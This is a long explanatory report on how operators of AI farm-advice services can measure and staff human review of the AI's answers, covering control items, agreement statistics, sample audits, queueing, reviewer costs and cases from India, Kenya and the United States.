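Suppose a reviewer gets two faulty and two correct control items a day among her 72 answers. After 20 working days she has stopped 30 of the 40 faulty items, a catch rate of 75 per cent, and spoiled 2 of the 40 correct ones. Her true catch rate could be from about 59 to 87 per cent, because 40 faulty items are enough to show a serious problem but too few to rank two competent colleagues. If only 27 of her 30 catches led to a safe answer, the chance that she corrects an error, called d in the review rule, is 27 ÷ 40, or about 68 per cent. The correct items she spoiled provide the rule's estimate of spoiled answers.

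Reviewers may catch some types of error much less often than the average. For example, the 30 catches might be 19 of 20 wrong doses and 11 of 20 answers that were wrong for the particular field. More reminders to be careful would do little to help reviewers catch the second type if they have no time to phone farmers.

Good control items are hard to make. Real errors the service has made are better than invented ones, because reviewers can recognize a clumsy invention as a test. Each item needs the original recording and photographs, and two specialists should agree on the verdict beforehand. For some items, "ask" should be the only right verdict, and a staff member should be ready to play the farmer when the reviewer phones. Reviewers should know that control items exist but not which cases they are, and the software must prevent control answers from reaching real farmers.

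Planting errors also makes them more common. In this example, the reviewer sees 2.7 bad drafts a day instead of 0.7, which probably keeps her more alert. Her measured catch rate therefore applies only while the control items continue.

### What a low override rate means

Many services instead report the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or block. It takes no extra work to collect, but very different situations can produce the same rate. In each row below, reviewers have read 1,000 drafts.

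| Service | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts stopped | Good drafts changed | Override rate | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 90 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0 |

Service A has good software and good reviewers. Service B has poor software, and its reviewers approve nine in ten of the software's errors. Service C would do as well or better without its reviewers.

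The Pezego trial in Ghana included no planted errors, so it cannot show how many faulty drafts the extension officers missed. Of the 135 drafts, the officers approved 102 as they stood, edited 14 without altering the agronomic content, and changed 19 in substance. Li and colleagues count the first two groups, 116 drafts or 86 per cent of the total, as correct because the officers accepted them. That may be right, but if the officers had noticed only half of the faulty drafts, 38 would have been faulty instead of 19, and the acceptance rate would have been the same.

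Override rates are more useful for spotting changes. If the software assigns cases at random, the share of faulty drafts should stay about the same throughout the day. If a reviewer then overrides 6 per cent of drafts before lunch but 1 per cent in the last hour, the most likely explanation is tiredness or haste.

### Blind double review and Cohen's kappa

In blind double review, two reviewers judge the same draft without seeing each other's verdicts. Hiding the verdicts matters even though both reviewers are human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people did worse when given inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

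Suppose two agronomists review the same 100 drafts:

| | B approves | B objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A objects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 drafts, which sounds excellent. But two people who each approved 90 per cent of drafts at random would also agree most of the time: both would approve 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and both would object to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Cohen's kappa removes this expected agreement:

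kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The agronomists' kappa was 0.44, so whether a farmer gets a corrected answer depends a good deal on which agronomist reviews the original.

Kappa also depends on how common objections are. If both agronomists objected to half the drafts and agreed on 90 per cent, kappa would be 0.80, so operators should not compare values from queues with very different shares of faulty drafts. They should also publish the table of counts used to calculate kappa. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 between the Ghanaian officers and an automated judge, but their counts yield about 0.84.

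The same table gives a rough estimate of the errors that both agronomists missed, if we assume that all their objections are justified and that they miss errors independently. B objected to half of the ten drafts that A objected to, so B seems to find about half of all errors. B found ten, so there are probably about 20 in total. The two together found 15, which leaves about five. The real number is likely to be higher, because an error that is hard for one agronomist to see is usually hard for the other too.

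A service that sends answers to farmers can reasonably start by having two specialists review a fifth of the answers, the share that Digital Green uses, provided a third settles any disagreements. For disputed diagnoses, a laboratory test is better than a third opinion.

### How many clean checks are enough

A sample audit of approved answers measures what still gets through. An operator whose auditor finds no errors can't conclude that there are none. If a share p of answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the result is close to a simple rule:

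95 per cent upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Random checks, all clean | The error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So 300 clean checks support the claim "below about 1 per cent". If the auditor finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and with two errors to about 2.1 per cent. The operator has to count those errors, because someone who fixes the fault, discards the sample and starts again until 300 checks come out clean will eventually succeed with almost any error rate.

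The rule holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If she would notice only 70 per cent of them, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean checks rises from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7). The limit also applies only to the mix of answers in the sample. If one answer in ten concerns pesticides, a sample of 300 contains about 30 pesticide answers, and even if all of them are clean, the error rate for pesticide advice could be close to 10 per cent. An operator who wants to claim less than 1 per cent for pesticides needs 300 clean pesticide answers.

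### Following up in the field

All these tests compare reviewers with other specialists' opinions. The only way to find out whether the advice worked is to check the crop, which takes some care. *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture* (Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested software forecasts rather than reviewers, but its procedure is a good model. The software predicted which vines in 140 hectares of Californian vineyard would develop red leaves. The vineyard's staff then walked the rows from September to December 2025 without seeing the predictions, and the researchers received the staff's records only after the software had made its forecasts. Someone who visits a farm to check a reviewed diagnosis should likewise not know what the reviewer decided.

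Laboratory tests detected red blotch virus, one of several possible causes of red leaves, in only 5 of 137 sampled vines. The walks could not have shown this. Infected vines can look healthy, so a service that follows up only on visible symptoms or complaints would miss them.

For most advice, the follow-up will be a phone call two or three weeks later. The caller should ask whether the farmer followed the advice before asking whether it worked, because many don't or can't. Farmers who lost a crop may be harder to reach, so an operator should try them several times instead of replacing them with others who answer. A plant with a harmless problem may recover whatever the farmer did.

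A randomised comparison deals with that last difficulty. The software randomly chooses which answers to send directly and which to send after review, and the operator compares the results. This measures both the harm from delay and the benefit of corrections. It is acceptable when errors in the advice would do little harm, but not for advice on spraying herbicide over a whole field. It also needs many farmers, with about 1,140 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in crop damage from 4 to 2 per cent.

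### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported of the common remedies is to have the reviewer judge the case before she sees the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, though it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times.

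Whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own may also matter less than expected. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested AI as a first or second opinion with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

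*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. A crop service could have the reviewer enter a diagnosis from the photographs, use software to compare it with the classifier's, and look more closely only at cases where the two disagree. This takes longer than approving a draft, so it suits diagnoses and product choices better than wording.

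The evidence on showing sources is mixed and mostly concerns explanations rather than sources. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that explained itself, although other features of those experiments may be responsible. *Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile such findings. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they can reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. That favours showing the line of the product label that gives the dose, which a reviewer can quickly compare with the advice. A fluent explanation of why the leaf must have rust may only make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

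Warnings on individual cases have some experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases, three of them with wrong ChatGPT recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both, the trial can't show which of the two helped. In crop advice, models trained on similar documents could share a mistake, and a green light on a bad draft might then make the reviewer less careful than no light at all.

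Limiting the daily load is sensible, but it has the weakest evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred (about 7 per cent), though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. That experiment tested time pressure on each case, so it provides little evidence about how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day. An operator can find a limit by comparing catch rates early and late in the shift. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent takes about 80 faulty control items in each half of the shift. A single reviewer who gets one in each half would need about 80 working days, but several reviewers could together reach the same number in a month.

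Dividing the work may help more than asking one person to check everything. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, this was a correlation across studies, and the 2024 analysis had only three such experiments. For crop advice, software could do the register and dose checks, since it doesn't tire, while the agronomist looks at the photographs and questions the farmer.

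## Staffing the review and counting its cost

Even when software handles the register and dose checks, an agronomist needs several minutes per answer to study the photographs and perhaps phone the farmer. How many agronomists a service needs depends mainly on how many answers they review and how long each review takes.

### The workload formula

reviewers on duty = questions a day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

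If each review takes 5 minutes and a reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, a service that receives 8,000 questions a day would need about 111 reviewers to check every answer (8,000 × 5 ÷ 360). Checking 15 per cent would take 17 reviewers, and checking 2 per cent would take 3. India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot receives about 8,000 questions a day, but Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) describes it as answering questions about government schemes such as farm credit and crop insurance, so few of its answers would need an agronomist.

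This result assumes 5 minutes per draft and changes in proportion to that figure. A reviewer who approves 80 per cent of drafts in 3 minutes each and spends 15 minutes phoning the farmer about each of the rest averages 5.4 minutes. At India's Kisan Call Centres, where agriculture graduates advise farmers by telephone, each adviser averaged 29 successful calls a day, according to an older government reply in the Parliament Digital Library. At that pace, answering 8,000 questions in a day would take 276 people. Reviewers should be faster, since they start with a finished draft and call-centre advisers may spend part of the day waiting for calls, but reviewers who phone most farmers will not be much faster.

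### From reviewers on duty to reviewers employed

The formula gives the number of reviewers at work on an average day. An operator has to employ considerably more, because farmers ask questions every day of the year and each reviewer works about 220 days.

Suppose the service reviews 15 per cent of its answers, or 1,200 a day. The first readings take 6,000 minutes. If a second reviewer reads a fifth of the answers, as at Digital Green, that adds 1,200 minutes. If one in ten of those double readings ends in a dispute that takes a senior agronomist 10 minutes, that adds 240 minutes. The total of 7,440 minutes requires 20.7 people on duty. Multiplying by 365 ÷ 220 to cover days off gives 34.3. If training and joint scoring sessions take up 5 per cent of working time, the service needs 37 employees, more than twice the 17 in the simple calculation.

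| Share reviewed | On duty, simple formula | Employed | Employed to cover a month with twice the average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 111 | 241 | 482 |
| 15 per cent | 17 | 37 | 73 |
| 2 per cent | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The doubling in the last column is an assumption, but demand does vary. *Data-driven insights from farmer call center logs in India*, a progress report with preliminary results, finds that call volume varies strongly with the monsoon and that calls come disproportionately from certain states and districts. Few operators will employ 73 people all year for one busy month. They can hire temporary staff, move holidays and training to the quiet season, or review fewer low-risk answers during the peak. Cutting every kind of review equally would be a mistake, because farmers also spray during the busy weeks.

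Staffing can depend more on the number of languages than on the volume of work. The Kisan Call Centres answer in 22 languages, from 6 am to 10 pm every day, according to mKisan's *Features of KCC*. Keeping one person available in one language for those 112 hours a week takes 2.8 people on 40-hour weeks. For 22 languages, that is about 62 people before allowing for holidays, even if some languages receive hardly any questions. A team of five, which is enough for the volume in a 2 per cent review, could not provide this coverage.

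Reviewers also have to be divided by crop, since a Swahili-speaking cassava specialist may know nothing about cotton. Five languages and four groups of crops make 20 combinations. Assigning two people to each, in case one is ill, would take 40 reviewers unless some can cover several combinations. An operator can reduce the number by having an interpreter join the call or by reviewing some languages only at set hours. An interpreter is safer than machine translation, which may have caused the error under review.

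### What the reviewers cost

The next table assumes a reviewer costs $10,000 a year in India, $15,000 in Kenya and $110,000 in the United States, including benefits, supervision and equipment. These are round planning figures. Salaries vary widely within each country, so an operator should replace these figures with local offers.

| Share reviewed | Employees | India | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
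| Every answer | 241 | $2.4 million | $3.6 million | $26.5 million |
| 15 per cent | 37 | $370,000 | $555,000 | $4.1 million |
| 2 per cent | 5 | $50,000 | $75,000 | $550,000 |

At 15 per cent, each reviewed answer costs about $0.84 in India, $1.27 in Kenya and $9.29 in the United States.

Public accounts offer a rough check on the Indian figure of $0.84. The government spent 395.9 million rupees on the Kisan Call Centres in the financial year 2020–21, according to Krishak Jagat's *Addressing Queries of Farmers in 22 languages*. The centres answered 5.47 million calls that year, according to Outlook India's *Govt To Revamp Kisan Call Centers With Advanced Communication Technologies*. That is about 72 rupees a call, or a little under a dollar at the exchange rate of the time. Prices have risen since, and answering a call is different work from reviewing a draft, but the figure seems to be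 in the right range.

The cost per call also depends on how busy the staff are. By 2022–23, answered calls had fallen to 3.35 million. If spending had stayed at the 2020–21 level, each call would have cost 118 rupees. A review team on fixed salaries also costs more per review in the dry season, when fewer questions come in.

These prices affect which reviews are worthwhile. An expected saving of 12.50 yuan on an irrigation answer doesn't justify a 50-yuan review, but it would justify one at the Indian price of about 6 yuan, provided the farmer loses nothing by waiting. It wouldn't justify one in the United States, where a review costs more than ten times as much.

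### Why waiting times rise sharply near full load

A team that is just large enough for the average day will keep many farmers waiting, because questions arrive unevenly. If two arrive in one hour and ten in the next, the reviewer can't use her idle time in the first hour to answer questions that haven't arrived yet. The less free time she has, the longer she takes to clear a queue once it forms.

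For a single reviewer, the simplest queueing model gives:

average wait before review = minutes per review × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of working time spent on reviews. The model assumes that questions arrive at random and that the time per review varies widely. At 80 per cent load and 5 minutes per review, the wait is 5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 20 minutes. At 95 per cent load, it is 95 minutes. The last column applies the same assumptions to ten reviewers sharing one queue.

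| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 48 minutes |

When ten reviewers share a queue, a farmer waits only if all ten are busy. If each reviewer handles a different language, they can't share a queue, and at 90 per cent load farmers wait 45 minutes on average instead of 3. Reviewers who speak two languages are therefore worth more to a service than their number of completed reviews suggests.

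The 17 reviewers in the simple calculation can read 1,224 answers a day. With 1,200 to review, their load is 98 per cent. Keeping it at 85 per cent would take 20 reviewers on duty. Without the three extra reviewers, the service will often miss spraying deadlines, even though the simple calculation makes them look unnecessary.

When demand exceeds capacity, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. If the monsoon doubles demand to 2,400 answers a day, the 17 reviewers fall behind by 1,176 a day. After a week they have more than 8,200 unread answers, nearly seven days' work. Reviewing urgent cases first protects those farmers but makes everyone else wait longer. An operator also has to count the hours when nobody is on duty, since a question sent at 10 pm waits until morning even if the team has spare capacity during its shift.

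### India's call centres and its AI assistant

Staff at the Kisan Call Centres have answered farmers' questions since 2004. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Kisan Call Centres in Tamil Nadu* (2025), a reply to parliament, describes 17 locations, which a contractor runs for the government. The advisers have degrees in agriculture or related subjects. When they can't answer a question, they bring a subject specialist into the call so the farmer doesn't have to ring again.

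Making that second step work took some effort. mKisan's *Implementation of Escalation Process* contains a letter that sent the states a revised, "more lucid and succinct" procedure for unanswered questions, presumably because they had found the earlier flow chart hard to follow. An AI service that plans to pass questions to outside experts should expect similar trouble, because those experts work for other organisations and have other duties.

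Staffing followed demand, at least in the early years. The centres had 212 advisers in May 2012, and the government later approved 376, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Food Processing Industries. A later reply from the Ministry of Agriculture confirms that the contractor had deployed all 376. In 2022–23 the centres answered 3.35 million of 3.52 million calls, or 95 per cent, according to Outlook India. That is good availability, but the figures don't measure how many of the answers were right.

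Bharat-VISTAAR, the government's AI assistant, has a separate telephone number, 155261, where an AI voice named Bharati answers calls 24 hours a day, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear whether Bharati can transfer a caller to a person. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *भारत-विस्तार प्लेटफॉर्म का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a March reply to parliament, lists a helpline, a chatbot, a web portal and an app, but mentions no transfer. Neither does *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), published in June by NITI Aayog, a government policy institute. It does mention assisted service centres, but helping a farmer use the platform is different from checking its advice. A transfer may exist even though neither document mentions it. If it doesn't, a farmer who doubts an answer has to know the call centres' number, dial it and explain the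 problem again.

The call centres might have room for such transfers. They answered about 15,000 calls a day in 2020–21 and about 9,200 in 2022–23, so with their 2020–21 staff they could take roughly 5,800 more. That would cover 2 per cent of 290,000 questions a day, which is close to one question a year from each of the 110 million land-owning farmers that NITI Aayog estimates India has. The margin would be smaller during the monsoon peak, and the contractor may have cut staff since. Even so, escalation on a national scale seems feasible with the staffing of 2020–21, whereas checking all 290,000 answers before sending them would take over 4,000 reviewers on duty.

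The government allocated 1.5 billion rupees to Bharat-VISTAAR in its 2026–27 budget, nearly four times what it spent on the call centres in 2020–21, so money doesn't appear to be the obstacle either. Language could be a harder constraint. The first phase covered Hindi and English. Andhra Jyothy, a Telugu newspaper, reports that in November 2026 Telangana moved to offer the service in Telugu. The call centres already have advisers who speak Telugu, so the state would not need to recruit a new team to answer transferred calls.

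A second group of experts is available through Kisan Sarathi, a platform that routes farmers' questions to scientists and the staff of farm science centres. It has a network of 4,767 scientists and has handled 1.92 million questions since July 2021, according to Press Information Bureau's *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026). If the scientists had answered all of them, each would have handled about 80 a year. Spreading rare cases over many part-time experts lets a service draw on knowledge that no small team could have. It also makes response times hard to guarantee, because most of these experts answer farmers only as a sideline.

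### Universities, retailers and contractors

American university extension services long relied on people alone to answer questions. Through Ask an Expert, now called Ask Extension, users sent in a question and received a reply hours or days later, often from a specialist in their own state. *A Cautious Embrace of LLMs* (Pitre, 2025) reports that the service collected about 400,000 questions and answers. If each answer took 10 minutes, the archive represents about 33 years of full-time work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year.

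The non-profit Extension Foundation used that archive to build ExtensionBot, which it launched in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. The team later replaced the bot's original software with an open-source language model. Staff choose which material goes in, even from official sources, so the specialists' work has shifted from answering individuals towards reviewing sources. Answering a question this way costs much less, and the person asking no longer has to wait. As of August 2025, however, the team had not tested the bot with farmers.

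ExtensionBot also depends on specialists continuing to answer new questions, because an archive has no answers about a pest that arrived last month until someone writes them. If universities stop staffing the human service because they have the bot, they will save money at first but then have fewer recent expert answers to feed into it.

Farm-supply retailers can add review to a job that already exists. Nutrien, a Canadian fertiliser company, owns a large retail chain whose crop consultants advise its customers. A consultant who uses AI to prepare a recommendation is also its reviewer, and she may have walked the field that week. If the software saves her 10 minutes of writing on each of eight recommendations a day, and checking each draft takes 5 minutes, she gains 40 minutes a day. The benefit to farmers depends on how the retailer uses that time. If it fills the time with more customers,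 she will know each farm less well. Customers pay for the service through the price of seed and chemicals, so her employer has an interest in what she recommends.

Contracted reviewers suit a service with sharp seasonal peaks, because the operator pays them only when it needs them. Paying per answer encourages rushing, since a contractor who earns $0.50 per answer makes $6 an hour by spending 5 minutes on each and $30 an hour by spending 1 minute. Hourly pay removes that incentive but can reward slowness. An operator that pays per answer should at least pay extra for phoning a farmer and make further work depend on the reviewer's catch rate. Contractors who review for a few weeks a year also need new training each season, including on products the authorities have withdrawn since the previous season.

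### FarmerChat without the extension agent

Digital Green changed FarmerChat's staffing model as the service grew. It began developing FarmerChat in 2023 as an assistant for extension agents. Answers reached farmers only through these agents, who could question them. OpenAI, whose models Digital Green used, reports that India's agriculture ministry validated every document in the knowledge base. It also quotes Digital Green's chief executive, Rikin Gandhi, describing the agents as "another stage of human review". By January 2024, over 4,500 agents in India and Kenya were using FarmerChat.

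O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that farmers then increasingly used the tool directly, without an agent. It gives the example of farmers who measure rice in bags, where a bag may hold 10 kilograms for one farmer and 5 for another who sells to a different buyer. An agent would know the local meaning or ask. O'Reilly also says that Digital Green manually reviewed 15 per cent of its usage logs, in addition to testing the system on golden answers.

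Log review is a sample audit, so it usually comes too late to help the farmer who asked. If Digital Green chose the 15 per cent at random and the same fault occurred in ten answers, reviewers would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.85^10). The agents could protect individual farmers, but only from errors they could recognise. Extension officers in Tanzania did worse than an app at naming cassava diseases from photographs, so FarmerChat probably lost more local knowledge than diagnostic skill.

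It is also unclear whether Digital Green kept reviewing 15 per cent of answers as its users grew. The four specialists in its Bihar review team could together read 288 answers a day at 5 minutes each, enough to cover 15 per cent of 1,920 questions. If a million users asked ten questions a year each, the service would receive about 27,400 a day, and a 15 per cent review would need 57 people on duty. Digital Green later began giving priority to certain groups of questions, perhaps partly because reviewing a fixed share would need so many staff.

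Some farmers seek a second opinion on the app's advice. For its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 60 Decibels interviewed 450 users in Kenya by telephone, one of whom said he confirmed the app's recommendations with an agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies, before applying them. This costs Digital Green nothing and may prevent a serious mistake, but the shop earns money from what it sells, and its staff may have less information than the app.

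### The claim of 35 cents per farmer

OpenAI's account includes an early estimate that FarmerChat could cut the cost of extension from $35 per farmer to $0.35. This projection comes from the organisations behind the product and was published when FarmerChat was about a year old. It gives no time period and no breakdown, so readers can't tell whether it includes the cost of reviewers.

If the period is a year, the figure of $0.35 per farmer is too low to include the extension agents. The same account gives a ratio of one agent to 650 farmers in India, which works out to $228 per agent, far less than an agent's annual pay. The estimate therefore seems to cover the software but leave out most of the cost of the people who were checking its answers at the time. It is a reasonable measure of the additional cost of giving existing agents a new tool, but comparing it with the full cost of traditional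 extension is misleading.

The $0.35 estimate could include a small amount of central review. With the Indian staffing costs above, reviewing every answer adds about 83 cents to each question the service receives. Reviewing 15 per cent adds about 13 cents, so a farmer who asked three questions would use up the whole estimate. Reviewing 2 per cent adds less than 2 cents, which leaves room for a dozen questions and the computing costs. An operator that quotes a cost per farmer should say how many questions it expects from each farmer and what share of the answers a person will check.

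### The supply of specialists

Money alone may not produce enough reviewers. India has over 400,000 extension agents, according to OpenAI's account, and Kenya has one agent for every 1,000 to 5,000 farmers. The older reply to India's parliament mentions 26,100 extension posts under one programme, of which the states had filled 15,506, or 59 per cent. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the states lacked suitable candidates or were slow to hire.

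The shortage of reviewers probably differs by skill. The Kisan Call Centres found hundreds of agriculture graduates when they expanded, so an Indian service should be able to recruit general reviewers. Plant pathologists who know a minor crop and speak the farmer's language are much scarcer. Hiring one full-time may take her away from a laboratory or university where she would also train others, so it can be better to pay for a few hours of her time each week.

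AI could also reduce the supply of future specialists. A young agronomist learns partly by answering routine questions, making small mistakes and having an older colleague correct them. If software answers those questions, employers have less reason to hire beginners, and in ten years fewer people may be able to judge the difficult cases. The risk is plausible, but evidence from farm advice is lacking. Calls to the Kisan Call Centres fell by 40 per cent between 2020–21 and 2022–23, but mostly before ChatGPT existed, so AI assistants can't have caused most of the drop.

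Software may also help beginners learn. An extension worker in Bihar told OpenAI that FarmerChat improved his knowledge and let him help more farmers in a day. His testimonial appears on a supplier's website and is little evidence of whether he could recognise a wrong answer. In western Kenya, using the Nuru app for two weeks barely improved extension officers' own diagnostic scores.

A review team can create training posts, but they cost money at first. Suppose two trainees each need 10 minutes per answer instead of 5. Together they complete 72 reviews a day, as many as one experienced reviewer. If an experienced colleague then rereads all 72 at 5 minutes each, she has no time that day for reviews of her own. The team therefore pays two extra salaries for no additional output until the trainees become faster and need less supervision. A commercial operator under pressure to cut costs will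 be tempted to hire only experienced people and leave the training to someone else. Governments and foundations that fund advisory services could prevent this by paying for trainees separately.

### Who pays

Large farms can pay for review directly. Even at $9 an answer, checking advice on a whole-field herbicide costs an American grower very little compared with the value of the crop. In the Kenyan survey, by contrast, the median user farmed one acre, and some users complained they could not afford the mobile data to use the app. McKinsey found that only 4 per cent of farmers worldwide paid for generative AI for farm-related tasks. For most smallholders, a government, a charity or a company with something to sell will have to pay the reviewer.

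Each source of funding has a weakness. Foundation grants often end before a service has any other income. Government contracts can last, as India's Kisan Call Centres show, but the Indian government sets no separate budget for each centre, so outsiders can't easily see what a particular language or state costs. Companies may prefer to pay for features that farmers notice at once, such as a new language, rather than for review, because farmers rarely notice an error that a reviewer stopped.

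### Spending the money on more farmers instead

An operator with a fixed budget could drop the reviewers and use the money to serve more people. The Kenyan survey supports this idea, since 83 per cent of the farmers interviewed had never had access to a similar service and 87 per cent could not easily find a good alternative. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, add that call centres may be unreachable or unhelpful for smallholders. Advice that is right most of the time can be a large improvement for a farmer who would otherwise guess.

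Spending money on serving more farmers can do much more good than spending it on review. The Indian service spends $370,000 a year to review 15 per cent of its answers. At $0.35 per farmer, the same money would serve over a million more people. If each of them gained $1 a year, the total gain would be about $1.06 million. The reviewers read 438,000 answers a year. If 1 per cent of those are harmful and the reviewers correct 70 per cent of them in time, they prevent harm in about 3,070 cases. Each case would have to save the farmer $345 on average to match the gain from serving more farmers, which is a lot for someone with one acre.

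Targeted review compares much better. Reviewing 2 per cent of answers costs $50,000, which could otherwise be spent reaching about 143,000 more farmers, who would gain $143,000 in total. If the operator selects risky advice so that 5 per cent of the reviewed answers are harmful, reviewers prevent harm in about 2,040 cases a year. Review then matches the $143,000 gain if it saves an average of $70 per case. Using the wrong herbicide on an acre of maize could easily cost more than that. A correction that also fixes a source document or a translation fault protects later farmers too, a benefit neither calculation includes.

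Reaching the next million farmers will probably also cost more than $0.35 each. About half of the Kenyan respondents had been to a university or polytechnic, and only 28 per cent were women. These people found the app comparatively easy to get and use. Farmers without a smartphone need a telephone line, a speech model for their language and perhaps someone to show them how the service works. The gains are also uncertain, because the 96 per cent of Kenyan users who said their farming had improved were judging their own results, and the survey had no comparison group of farmers without the app.

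Expanding a service to more farmers also increases the need for review. If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, doubling the number of farmers doubles the number who receive a harmful one, and the new users may be less able to notice it than a university graduate who checks with the agrovet. An operator that adds a language without anyone who can review answers in it won't know whether those answers are as good as its existing ones.
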